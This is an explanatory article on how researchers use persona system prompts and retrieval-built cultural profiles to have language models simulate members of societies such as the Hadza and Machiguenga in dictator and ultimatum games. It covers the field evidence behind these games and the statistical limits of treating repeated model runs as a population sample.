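# Using persona system prompts to make language models simulate members of specific cultures in economic experiments

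## Economic games, cultural differences and simulated players

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer questions in the voice of almost anyone a user describes. Since about 2022, some economists and computer scientists have used this ability to run experiments without human subjects. In some of these experiments, a researcher gives the model a written description of a people and tells it to play an economic game as a representative member. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, did this for six small societies, including the Hadza, who hunt and gather in northern Tanzania, and the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the kind of population that most behavioural research has studied.) They call the simulated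 players "synthetic cultural agents" and offer them as a cheap way to try out an experiment before taking it to the field. Whether researchers can learn anything about the Hadza or the Machiguenga from the simulated answers depends on what the games measure in people and how much people differ when they play them.

### The games

The dictator game has the simplest rules. An experimenter gives one player ten dollars and tells her that she may pass any part of it to a stranger, who has no say. A player who cares only about her own money keeps all ten. Among university students, who have supplied most of the data, the most common gift is nothing. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) puts their average gift at 20 to 30 percent. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled more than a hundred such experiments. The average gift across some 41,000 decisions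 was about 28 percent; 36 percent of dictators kept everything and 17 percent split the money evenly.

The ultimatum game adds a veto. One player, the proposer, offers some of the ten dollars to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, both collect their shares, and if she refuses, both get nothing. In game theory, a responder who wants only money accepts anything above zero, and a proposer who knows this offers the smallest amount the rules allow. Students, however, most often offer half and on average offer 40 to 45 percent, and responders turn down an offer of two dollars about half the time. Raising the stake to as much as three months' income barely changes these results.

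A proposer in the ultimatum game may make a large offer for selfish reasons. Suppose she has ten dollars to split, and responders always accept four dollars but accept one dollar only two times in three. Offering four leaves her with six dollars for certain, while offering one leaves her with nine dollars two-thirds of the time, which also averages six. She could therefore offer four only because she fears a refusal. In the dictator game the recipient cannot refuse, so any money the proposer gives needs another explanation.

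The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more once one owns it. Without it, someone who thinks a mug is worth ten dollars should pay up to ten dollars for it, and should sell it for anything above ten if she already has one. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, describe a test at Cornell University in which they gave mugs to every other student in a class and opened a market. Since chance had decided who got a mug, about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands, but the four rounds produced only four, one, two and two trades. The typical owner wanted $5.25, about twice the $2.25 to $2.75 that the typical buyer would pay. The students understood the market, since they had just traded tokens with an assigned cash value almost exactly as theory predicts.

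### Fifteen small-scale societies

Until the mid-1990s, people seemed to play the ultimatum game in much the same way everywhere. Students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Tokyo and Yogyakarta offered similar shares, and many economists began to build models around an innate sense of fairness or taste for punishing unfair people. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich then ran the game in the Machiguenga village of Camisea. *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?* (Henrich, 2000) reports on 21 pairs who each divided 20 soles, about 2.3 days' pay from the logging and oil companies that sometimes hired there. The average offer was 26 percent, and the most common was 15 percent. Responders rejected only one offer. Several told Henrich that they would accept any money, however much the proposer kept, and they seemed to consider it bad luck that they were not proposers themselves.

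To check whether his procedure had caused this, Henrich repeated the game with graduate students in Los Angeles. He used the same instructions and a stake of $160, which again came to about 2.3 days' pay. He recruited from a single department because it had about 70 adults, as Camisea did. The students offered 48 percent on average, or $4.80 of every $10, compared with $2.60 in Camisea.

The result from one village could have been a fluke, so in 1997 a research network of the MacArthur Foundation brought together twelve field researchers and several economists to test more groups. They redesigned the games for players who could not read and took them to fifteen small-scale societies, meaning small communities that live mainly by foraging, herding or small farming. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) gave the first results, and the 2005 paper reported them in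 detail. Every group played the ultimatum game, with 564 pairs in all. Each player played once, with an unknown partner, for real stakes worth at least a day's local wages. Only three groups played the dictator game.

Average ultimatum offers ranged from 26 to 58 percent of the stake, and no group behaved as pure self-interest predicts. Refusal rates varied even more. In four groups nobody refused an offer, although one of them, the Quichua of Ecuador, made many low offers. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half about as often as low ones. In the three dictator games, average gifts were between 20 and 32 percent, and zero was never the most common choice, whereas among students it is.

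Fear of refusal explains some of the generosity. For each group whose refusals allowed an estimate, Henrich and colleagues calculated the offer that would have earned a proposer the most. The average offer exceeded it in every such group, though clearly so in only about half of them. Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain the difference. For it to account for the offers of Shona farmers in Zimbabwe, a proposer would have to value a 50% chance of winning nine dollars at four cents. But proposers who had no idea how others would respond, and assumed the worst, would have offered roughly what these people did.

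For the differences between groups the project has a more ambitious explanation. It rests on two rankings. One orders the societies by how far their economic life depends on cooperation beyond the immediate family. The other orders them by market integration, which in the 2005 version combines reliance on buying and selling with settlement size and political complexity. The field researchers made most of the rankings by standing in a line and swapping places with their neighbours until nobody needed to move. The fitted equation is

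average offer = 0.261 + 0.021 × C + 0.012 × M

where C is the score for cooperation and M the score for market integration. For the Machiguenga (C = 1, M = 4.5) it gives 34 percent, well above the 26 percent they offered. For the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia (C = 7, M = 9) it gives 52 percent, somewhat below the 58 percent observed. The two scores together account for 47 percent of the variation in group averages. The first report, with a simpler measure of market integration, had put the figure at 68 percent.

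These results are group averages. A player's group accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in individual offers, so most of the variation is between people in the same society. The players' sex, age, schooling and relative wealth do not consistently explain that variation. Henrich and colleagues also could not tell whether market life makes people more willing to share with strangers or whether that willingness leads people into market life.

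Henrich and colleagues suggest that players bring their way of life into a cash game by asking which familiar situation it resembles. In Lamalera, a designated person divides each whale into set portions for the crew and others, and players may have seen a stake worth ten days' wages in the same way. Among the Au and Gnau, a large unsolicited gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt and in a lower position, which would explain why players refused offers of more than half. These readings are plausible but flexible. The Hadza and the Aché of Paraguay both share meat widely, yet Henrich and colleagues cite the sharing to explain high offers among the Aché, and the complaints and evasions that surround it to explain low ones among the Hadza.

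The market account also fits poorly with results from the dictator game. Engel found that people in more developed countries give less, and *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of both games, treats this as a possible contradiction because development and market integration go together. This may be partly because the games measure something narrow. In an essay on the website Evonomics, members of the project argue that brief cash exchanges evoke "market norms" and do not tap generosity to family or loyalty to friends. On that view, a low offer to an unknown partner is poor evidence that a people is stingy.

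### Why there is so little field evidence

Studies like these are slow. Camisea was at least eight hours by river from the nearest towns. Henrich explained the game to his first players there in Spanish, and a bilingual schoolteacher explained it again in Machiguenga. Each player then heard it a third time alone and had to answer practice questions. Henrich excluded those who still could not answer them after more than thirty minutes. In a proposal for a second phase of the project, Henrich and Ensminger say that most of the team had worked at their field sites for years.

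Even with that effort, the samples are small, with only ten pairs each among the Torguud and Kazakh herders of Mongolia. Conditions also varied between sites. In Lamalera, players divided packs of cigarettes because using cash would have looked like gambling, and a few researchers invented low offers to see whether responders would refuse them. Henrich and colleagues argue that such variations are too minor to produce the broad pattern, though they do not rule out some influence from the experimenters. González Bonorino and colleagues cite ethical concerns as another obstacle.

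Researchers want more such evidence because most of the rest comes from narrow samples. González Bonorino and colleagues put WEIRD populations at about 13 percent of humanity, and within them experimenters have mostly recruited students. *What makes us WEIRD people?* (MacroBusiness, 2011) reports on a 2010 paper in which Henrich and colleagues examined how such populations differ psychologically from others. Results from narrow samples can agree with one another and still mislead, as the student results did before anyone played the game in Camisea. *Cultural values and behavior in dictator, ultimatum and trust games* (Chai, Dorj and Sherstyuk, 2018) defines culture as the distribution of preferences and beliefs across a population. For many peoples, nobody has sampled that distribution with these games. The Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil, one of the six peoples that González Bonorino and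 colleagues simulated, had no documented result in any of the three experiments.

### How a language model becomes a player

A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text, picks one, and repeats. To make the model a player in an economic game, a researcher first tells it whom to play, usually in the system prompt, which is the instruction a model receives before the conversation begins. The person or kind of person named in the instruction is the persona. The persona can be as short as "You are a libertarian" or as long as a full description of a people's economy, kinship and values.

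Because the model picks its words partly by chance, the same question can bring different answers. A setting called temperature governs how much they differ. The model gives each candidate word *i* a score z_i and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T is the temperature. At T = 1, the probabilities stay as the model computed them. Suppose these are 70 percent for "yes" and 30 percent for "no". Lowering T to 0.5 raises "yes" to about 84 percent, and with T close to zero the answer is "yes" every time. Raising T to 2 lowers "yes" to about 60 percent. González Bonorino and colleagues kept T at 1.

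González Bonorino and colleagues also used the strategy method, which Reinhard Selten described in 1967. In an ordinary ultimatum game, the responder answers a single offer. Under the strategy method, she says in advance how she would answer every possible offer, from zero to ten dollars, and the experimenter applies her answer to the offer actually made. This shows where she starts to refuse, even if nobody makes a low offer. The method suits language models because extra questions take very little compute. The researchers asked each agent to accept or reject eleven splits, in steps of ten percent, and repeated every question 100 times. Henrich's responders in Camisea each answered only one offer, so the human and simulated refusals come from slightly different tasks.

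### The first simulated subjects

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, which began to circulate in 2022, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) were among the first to run the ultimatum game with simulated players. They wrote a short scene in which, for example, Mr. Wagner offers Ms. Huang four dollars out of ten, and had the model complete a sentence about her decision. Each persona was only a title and a surname, drawn from 1,000 combinations covering five racial groups. The researchers ran 10,000 pairs of names through all eleven whole-dollar offers.

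In this test, players simulated by the largest model followed the human pattern. They nearly always accepted half the money or more and rarely accepted a dollar or nothing. Players simulated by smaller models accepted fair and unfair offers at about the same rate. The players' titles also affected acceptance. Simulated men accepted two dollars from a woman 60 percent of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man 20 percent of the time. Studies of people have also found gender differences, but not consistent ones.

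It is hard to tell how much of this was simulation and how much was recall, because the models' training text almost certainly contained accounts of the ultimatum game. Aher and colleagues wrote new variants of their three other experiments to avoid this problem, but did not do so for the ultimatum game. In one of those other experiments, most of the people simulated by the newer models gave exactly the right number when asked for obscure quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. Real crowds do not do this, so a model can become a worse imitation of a person as it becomes more accurate.

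In 2023, the economist John Horton justified using language models as simulated people by comparing them to *Homo economicus*. Economists give this imaginary agent money, information and preferences, then deduce its choices. Horton proposed giving a language model the same things and simulating its choices instead, and called it *Homo silicus*. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) repeats the exercise with newer models. In simple dictator games, a model told to care only about equity chose equal outcomes, and one told to look after itself chose selfish ones. Without such instructions, some models maximised the total payoff and others leaned towards selfishness.

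In another experiment, Horton and colleagues gave the model personas ranging from socialist to libertarian and asked it to judge a shop that raised the price of snow shovels after a storm. The left-leaning personas judged the shop more harshly. Even at a temperature of 1, all 100 answers were the same in about half of the combinations of persona and price. Horton and colleagues regard the method as closer to economic theory than to data collection, because it can suggest what to look for but researchers still have to confirm the result with people.

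When a prompt gives only a surname or a one-line political label, the model fills in the rest of the person from its training. González Bonorino and colleagues instead put much of that detail in the prompt, describing how a people lives, what it values and how it shares.

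## The cultural profile: how a description of a people becomes a system prompt

A cultural profile is a description of a people's way of life that a researcher places in the system prompt. Much of the evidence on whether persona prompts work comes from studies of simpler ways to tell a model whom to play.

### Four ways to convey a culture

The shortest cultural profile is only a label, such as a nationality or the surname in "Ms. Huang", and the model fills in the rest.

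A researcher can also list demographic details, such as age, sex, education and income. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) describes personas built from the records of real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Each prompt tells the model to answer strictly from its persona's point of view.

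A third method is to describe a way of life or an outlook. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) argue that demographic traits are only indirect proxies for the values that shape people's answers, so they write personas from survey answers about values. To compare methods, they change one slot in the system instruction and keep the survey question and answer scale the same. In one condition the slot contains only a country's name, and in others they add a persona made of demographic details or of values. The profiles of González Bonorino and colleagues also describe a way of life, but they cover a whole people instead of one respondent.

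Finally, a researcher can write the prompt in another language, such as Greek or Hindi, hoping that the model will draw on text by speakers of that language and answer more as they would.

Researchers often combine these methods, sometimes without meaning to. A profile of the Hadza normally includes the word "Hadza", which gives the model a label along with the description.

### From a web search to a profile

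González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja tried three ways of writing profiles in *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, the late-2025 revision of their paper. They preferred the one that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches documents and puts passages from them in the prompt, and the model writes from those passages instead of from memory.

The researchers started with a Google search. For the Hadza, they searched for "What characterizes the hazda tribe?", and Google returned pages about the Hadza despite the misspelling. The paper lists five of them: an encyclopedia entry from National Geographic, the Wikipedia article, a public-radio story about gut bacteria and diet, a page from a conservation charity, and a blog post claiming that the tribe's way of life is "depression-proof".

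A program then downloads the text and cuts it into 2,000-word chunks, each starting with the last 200 words of the one before. A 5,000-word page gives three chunks: words 1 to 2,000, words 1,801 to 3,800, and words 3,601 to 5,000. Because of the overlap, a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk appears whole in the next.

Next, the program has to choose which chunks to use. González Bonorino and colleagues did not want to pass on everything, because a model can read only so much text at once and tends to miss information in the middle of a long prompt. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers in such a way that texts about similar things get similar lists. The program does this for the request and for every chunk and then compares them, for instance with the dot product:

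q · c = q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + qₙcₙ

Here q is the list for the request and c is the list for a chunk. Suppose each list had only two numbers and the request were (0.8, 0.6). A chunk about kinship at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96, and a chunk about gut bacteria at (0, 1) would score 0.6, so the program would rank the kinship chunk higher. The program keeps the ten chunks with the highest scores.

This step may filter less than it seems to. If the five listed pages were the only ones and had 4,000 words each, they would yield 15 chunks, and two-thirds of them would get through. In the published code, the request is also the instruction to write a general profile, so the program looks for passages about topics such as lifestyle and kinship, not specifically about how people treat money or strangers.

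A second model receives the ten chunks and writes the profile. It is instructed to use only the material provided and to cover lifestyle, average age, culture, economic system, political ideologies, values, kinship and social organization. González Bonorino and colleagues tested Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o for this step and found Claude's profiles more coherent and detailed. The code in their appendix, however, uses GPT-4 and limits its output to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 375 English words. Ten full chunks contain 20,000 words, so the profile is about one-fiftieth as long as its source material.

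The limit cuts off the model's output. The prompt does not mention it and instructs the model to write a "detailed and comprehensive" text. If the model covers the topics in the order given and writes too much, the profile will lack kinship and social organization, the topics that bear most directly on who shares with whom. The limit may not have applied to profiles written by Claude, since the published code covers only GPT-4.

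### The alternatives they rejected

The simplest alternative is to prompt a model to write the profile from its training data alone, which González Bonorino and colleagues call direct prompting. It is quick and cheap, but they rejected it because the model sometimes made things up, gave no sources, and had no information newer than that data. The profiles often needed correcting in further conversation, and some were cut off at the token limit. The published code sets the same limit for all three methods, so truncation is not specific to direct prompting.

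They also tried a search agent, a model that writes its own questions and looks up the answers. For the Yanomami, it searched for information on their lifestyle, then culture, then economic system, and received a handful of Google snippets each time. When it ran out of questions or reached ten rounds, it combined the answers into a profile. The researchers saw no invented facts in these profiles, but they were often too short, and the method was slow and used many more tokens. The researchers also could not easily see which pages the agent had used or restrict it to certain ones, though they note that newer software has largely solved this last problem.

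González Bonorino and colleagues rate RAG highest for reliability, transparency and ease of customisation. The ratings are verbal, such as "high" and "moderate", and are not based on checking the profiles against ethnographies. Some of RAG's advantage over direct prompting could also come from a better model. According to a note under the ratings, direct prompting used GPT-3.5 and the other two methods used GPT-4, although the printed code has GPT-4 for all three. The transparency rating is better supported, because a reader can open the list of pages and see what went into the profile.

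Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on texts about one people, would have been a more thorough approach. González Bonorino and colleagues accept that it might give more control over the output, but it needs a large body of text for each people, and little text exists for many small societies. RAG also lets them update a profile without retraining the model.

### Inside the prompt

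The finished profile goes to another model, GPT-3.5, which plays the games. The researchers chose it because it was cheap and fast, and they saw no significant gain in reasoning or coherence when they tried GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. All three models are now several generations old.

The prompt begins by telling the model that it belongs to a tribe with certain characteristics, and continues: "You must answer as if you were a representative member of such tribe." The profile comes next, between two dashed lines, followed by a sentence saying that the model has been selected for an experiment, and then the game.

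In the ultimatum game, the prompt tells the proposer that it has $10, equal to a day's work, to divide with another "tribe member" whose identity it will not learn. It explains what happens if the other accepts or refuses, and points out that $5 is an equal split. It then asks whether the agent would offer a particular sum. The agent must begin with "Yes" or "No" and then briefly justify its answer.

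Several details of this wording could affect the answers. The remark about the equal split draws attention to fairness. When the researchers run the model without a profile, they call the partner a "player" and the model a "helpful assistant", so the two conditions differ in more than the profile.

The dictator game departs further from the original. The synthetic dictator is told that an experimenter proposes it give "at most" a certain amount, and it must accept or reject the proposal instead of choosing a sum. Rejecting a proposal of $5 could mean that $5 is too much or too little.

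The test of the endowment effect is a conversation, without a fixed script, with a chatbot that runs on Claude 3 and Llama 3. The researcher first asks the agent what foods it likes, then shows it a picture of two of them.

The Hadza agent shows how the process works. The search finds the five pages, the program cuts them up and passes on the best chunks, and the writing model condenses these into a profile. GPT-3.5 then receives the profile, the rules and the question of whether it would offer $6 out of $10. In the published example, it answers "No", citing Hadza culture's strong emphasis on equality and fairness, as seen in communal sharing. Asked in another run whether it would accept $6, it also answers "No", on the grounds that it would then get more than the proposer. Each is one answer out of 100, and the first was not typical, since the agent agreed to offer $6 in 65 runs.

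González Bonorino and colleagues use the explanations to check that the model has understood the game. They also see the culturally specific vocabulary as evidence that the profile influences the model's words. The profile clearly influences the words of the explanation, but the model writes its text in order and is told to decide before explaining. The explanation cannot have affected the decision, and it may not describe what did affect it.

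### What 500 tokens leave out

A profile covers eight topics in about 375 words, or fewer than 50 words per topic. That is enough to say that the Hadza hunt, gather and share their food, but it leaves little room for details that complicate this description.

When a description of a people is turned into a profile, differences within that people are likely to be lost first. González Bonorino and colleagues note in their own summary of the field data that Hadza dictators gave less in smaller camps and that gifts among the Tsimané of Bolivia varied by village. A profile that gives each people one set of values can't represent this variation.

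A short profile also has little room for exceptions to the rules, such as the complaints and evasions that surround meat-sharing among the Hadza. A model told only that the Hadza are egalitarian may therefore split the money evenly. How people share also depends heavily on what they are sharing and with whom, and it is hard to cover in a short profile whether a rule about dividing meat among neighbours extends to cash for an unnamed partner.

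A summary also tends to obscure disagreements between sources and omit their dates. For example, the search agent found snippets that gave the Yanomami population as about 29,000 and 35,000. That difference hardly matters for a ten-dollar game, but it matters more when one source describes a village before wage labour arrived and another describes it afterwards, because a profile can merge the two into a community that never existed.

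### Does the description add anything to the name?

The instructions to the synthetic agents refer only to "a tribe", yet the Hadza agent explains its choice "as a member of the Hadza tribe", presumably taking the name from the profile. The name alone could trigger whatever GPT-3.5 had learned about the Hadza in training, possibly including the results of economic games. Comparing an agent with a profile to a model without one cannot separate the effect of the description from that of the name, so researchers would need a third condition in which the prompt gives only the name.

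*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports a test of this kind for South Korea. The researchers asked a model to choose between two options on environmental questions and compared its answers with Koreans' survey answers. They started with a full persona and removed information step by step. The table shows how often the answer was option A.

| Question | Full persona | Demographics only | "Korean citizen" | No persona | Human survey |
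|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental priority | 90% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| Environmental means | 43% | 38% | 16% | 18% | 54% |

The label "Korean citizen" made almost no difference. Demographic details brought the answers closer to the survey, and the full persona brought them closer still, though they remained 22 and 11 percentage points away on the two questions. The extra detail did not reproduce the differences between groups of Koreans. On the second question, the personas put demographic groups in the same order as the survey in only 10 of 22 comparisons. These results cover two questions in one country, but they give some support to the idea that describing a people can bring a model's answers closer to theirs than naming them does.

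### Naming the country and changing the language

In an earlier and much larger test, a label did help. Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin (2024), in *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model*, had GPT-3.5 simulate 7,286 people from 14 European countries and Israel who had taken part in an experiment on populist news by Linda Bos and colleagues. Each participant read an article predicting economic decline. One version gave only the facts, and the others blamed political elites, immigrants or both. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with five statements that measured how persuaded they were and how ready to act.

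For each participant, Kwok and colleagues gave the model a questionnaire that was already partly filled in. It contained the person's demographic details, their answers about how disadvantaged they felt, and the article they had read. The model only had to supply the next rating. The researchers then fitted the same equation to the human and the simulated ratings. In its simplest form it is

P = P̄ + C + λ_D D + λ_E E + λ_I I

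where P is how persuaded a participant was and P̄ is the average. D is how disadvantaged the participant felt. E is 1 if the article blamed elites and 0 otherwise, and I does the same for immigrants. C is the country term, which shows how far people in one country were above or below the average once the other factors are accounted for. Each λ gives the size of an effect.

Kwok and colleagues measured how often a term had the same sign in both sets of results, allowing for the uncertainty of the estimates. The signs of the country terms agreed 51 percent of the time when the prompt did not mention the country, about what guessing would give, and 70 percent when it did. Agreement on the other effects hardly changed, rising from 62 to 64 percent. Naming the country therefore helped mainly with the differences between countries.

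Agreement in sign is a lenient standard, however, because the effects can still differ widely in size. With other factors held constant, Swedish participants were 0.78 points less persuaded than average, while simulated Swedes were only 0.04 points less persuaded. The model exaggerated other effects. Blaming elites, for example, raised persuasion by 0.07 points among people and by 0.57 points in the simulation.

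Kwok and colleagues then translated the prompts, had native speakers check the translations, and kept the country's name in. When they addressed every participant in the same language, the country terms still matched fairly well for each of the twelve languages. When they addressed each participant in the main language of their own country, the match was no longer significantly better than chance.

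Two further tests help explain this. In one, the researchers shuffled the languages among the countries, so that everyone in a country still got the same language, and the match was again poor. In the other, they gave each participant a random language, and the match recovered. Kwok and colleagues write that "prompting language makes a difference, but not the correct difference." Each language seems to push the model's answers in some direction. If a whole country gets one language, this push becomes part of the country's result, but if the languages are mixed, the pushes average out.

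More recent studies also find that language changes the answers. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play an ultimatum game that allowed several rounds of bargaining. The only persona was an instruction to "speak and bargain only in" Hindi, Gujarati or Punjabi, and the English games had no such instruction. Responders accepted 93 percent of offers in English, 87 percent in Punjabi and 84 percent in Gujarati. Opening offers averaged 38 out of 100 in Punjabi and 43 in English. The Punjabi offers stayed low when the researchers reworded the instruction or wrote it in Punjabi. Sinha and colleagues did not compare the models with human players, so we cannot tell from their results whether Punjabi speakers bargain this way.

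Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a model with people, though on moral judgments instead of games. They asked the model questions in several languages and compared its answers with those from two large international surveys. The answers varied with the language, but they did not preserve the moral differences between countries, and they matched people in WEIRD countries best. So far, there is little reason to expect a translated prompt to replace a cultural profile. It would probably work even less well for small societies, whose languages appear much less often in training text than Greek or Hebrew.

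### How the wording of a persona changes the answers

Two prompts that describe the same person in the same language can produce different answers. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) examined the prompts in 47 papers and found nine common types. Some address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some describe a third person, and some imitate an interview in which the persona has already answered questions about itself. Each of these formats may identify the persona by a name such as "Ms. Hernandez", a plain description, or labelled categories such as "gender: female".

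Lutz and colleagues tried all nine types on five models, with personas covering 15 combinations of race and gender. They asked the models for self-descriptions and counted the words that appeared significantly more often for one group than for white or male personas. "Resilience" was typical of Black personas and "heritage" of several non-white groups. Names and interviews produced fewer such words than plain descriptions did, and generally led to more varied self-descriptions.

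All the prompts were in English, but when one model received a plain third-person description of a Hispanic person, 99 percent of its self-descriptions were not in English. With the interview format, all of them were in English. The format mattered less on opinion surveys. For the best model, the average distance from real Americans' answers was 0.12 to 0.14 depending on the format, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Two of the five models did worse than random.

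The prompts for synthetic cultural agents combine a direct instruction ("You are a member of a tribe") with an explicit description. Lutz and colleagues found that this combination was among the more prone to stereotypes for American personas. They did not test economic games or small societies, so the problem may not carry over. But the word "tribe" has strong associations, and it would be easy to test whether replacing it with "community" or "people" changes the agents' offers.

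Some researchers now deliberately vary the wording. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, wrote three versions of the instruction and three of the persona, and gave each simulated respondent one of each at random. They also shuffled the order of the questions and of the persona's attributes. This makes a result less likely to depend on one turn of phrase. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) reports that simulated personas vary systematically between prompts with the same meaning, and proposes a statistical test for this problem. The 100 repetitions that González Bonorino and colleagues ran do not address the problem, because every repetition of a question used the same words.

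## The representative member: what repeated answers from one profile measure

A synthetic cultural agent has to answer as "a representative member" of a people. That phrase can mean the average person, the most common type of person, or someone picked at random, and each meaning can require a different answer in the same game.

### Average, most common or picked at random

In a hypothetical village, 100 people play the dictator game with ten dollars each. Fifty give nothing and fifty give half. A model that plays the average villager gives $2.50, which no villager gives. A model that plays the most common type has no single type to play, because the two are equally common. If one villager switches from giving nothing to giving half, the most common gift becomes five dollars, although the average rises by only five cents. A model that plays a random villager gives nothing in about half of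 its runs and five dollars in the rest. A researcher could discover the two groups only from a model of this last kind.

Human players in the dictator games that Engel pooled were also divided. Many gave nothing, many gave half, and the average gift lay in between.

In the ultimatum game, ignoring such divisions can lead to a wrong prediction. Suppose the stake is $10, half the villagers accept any offer, and the other half refuse anything below $5. Their average minimum demand is $2.50, so an "average" responder would accept $3 and leave the proposer with $7. But half the villagers would refuse $3, so a proposer who offered it would earn only $3.50 on average and would do better by offering $5.

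Economists use the term "representative agent" for a single decision-maker who stands for a whole population. González Bonorino and colleagues use it for their synthetic agents and state that "we do not model population variance." They repeat each question 100 times to capture what they call within-subject variation. By their description, the synthetic Hadza agent is therefore one imaginary person who answers every question 100 times, not a sample of 100 Hadza.

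### One prompt, a hundred answers

All 100 runs of a question use the same prompt, so the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" stay the same from run to run, and only the random draw differs. The Machiguenga agent answered "Yes" in 20 of 100 runs when asked whether it would give the other player nothing, which suggests that the model gives "Yes" a probability of around 20 percent after this prompt.

That number describes the model and the prompt. It would also describe the Machiguenga if the model had learned what share of them would give nothing. But González Bonorino and colleagues found no published dictator game with the Machiguenga, so nobody can check whether it has.

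In at least one case, the answers cannot represent a population. The Yanomami agent answered 1,100 questions in the dictator game, 100 for each of eleven possible gifts, and said "Yes" four times. A real dictator has to give some amount, even if it is zero, so if each run stood for a different villager, there should have been roughly 100 or more "Yes" answers. Each run also covers only one amount, so a researcher cannot tell whether a simulated villager who said "No" to giving nothing would have said "Yes" to giving half.

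The model's answers often hardly vary. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate someone's ability from 1 to 5 after reading a sentence with "even" or "only". "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is a poor cook, and "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests that he is a good one. The 108 human participants' ratings averaged 2.07 for "even" and 4.31 for "only". The model answered each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1. It showed the same general tendency as people, but it rated the "only" sentences 5 every time.

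Brousse and Radpour then tried temperatures from 0 to 2 on some of the sentences, and the ratings still barely changed. This follows from the temperature formula. If a model gives one answer a probability of 99.99 percent at a temperature of 1, doubling the temperature lowers this only to about 99 percent. When the model is less certain, a higher temperature spreads its answers more. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports this for a well-known experiment in operations management, the study of how firms run production and stock. The model's answers clustered on a few options while people's covered a wide range, and raising the temperature narrowed the gap. High temperatures also often produced unusable output. Even when the spread looks human, it comes from added randomness in word choice, whereas people's answers differ because their views do.

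### What more repetitions add

The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off through chance alone. For a share p estimated from n runs, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model has a 20 percent probability of giving a certain answer, the standard error of the observed share is 4 percentage points with 100 runs and 0.4 points with 10,000. A researcher can reduce this error by adding runs, as far as the budget allows, but it measures only how far the observed share is likely to be from the model's own probability.

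The distance from the human population has a second part, the difference b between the model's probability and the true share. The typical total error is

√(b² + p(1 − p) / n)

and more runs shrink only the second term. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use an example in which 40 percent of real people would give a certain answer and the model gives it 60 percent of the time. The table applies the two formulas to those numbers. It assumes that the runs average exactly 60 percent, and the interval is the usual 95 percent confidence interval.

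| Runs | Standard error | Interval | Typical error about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 points | 30–90% | 25 points |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 50–70% | 21 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 57–63% | 20 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 59–61% | 20 points |

The interval is wide enough to include the true 40 percent with ten runs but not with 100, and further runs only make the result look more precise. In the simulation that Huang and colleagues plot, the interval excludes the true value from about 18 answers onwards.

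The same problem affects significance tests. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really no difference. Suppose the model says "Yes" in exactly 50 percent of runs with one profile and 52 percent with another. With 100 runs of each, the p-value is about 0.78, which is not statistically significant. With 10,000 runs of each, it is about 0.005, which would usually count as significant. The extra runs measure the model's response to the two prompts more precisely, but they provide no new information about the people either profile describes.

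A small p-value therefore shows that two prompts lead to different answers. This applies to the tests that González Bonorino and colleagues report, such as the one comparing how often the Machiguenga agent (20 times) and the Aché agent (three times) answered "Yes" to giving nothing. Two differently worded profiles of the same people could also produce a small p-value.

Guides to research with language models warn against counting runs as participants. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that this exaggerates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends counting independent units, such as distinct prompts. By that count, each of the six peoples has a sample of one profile. Ten profiles written from different sources, with ten runs each, would cost about as much to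 run as one profile with 100 runs. They would show how far the result depends on who wrote the sources and how the model summarised them, but they would still not be a sample of the people described.

Huang and colleagues propose a way to estimate how many human respondents a model can stand in for. They take questions that people have already answered and find the largest number of simulated answers per question at which a confidence interval computed from those answers still contains the human result for nearly all the questions. If that number is small, the model carries little information about the population. They tested eight models on 385 opinion questions put to Americans and 412 mathematics questions put to students, and the results differed considerably between models and between the two sets of questions. The method requires human answers to similar questions, which a researcher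 simulating the Yanomami would first have to collect.

### Most of the variation is within countries

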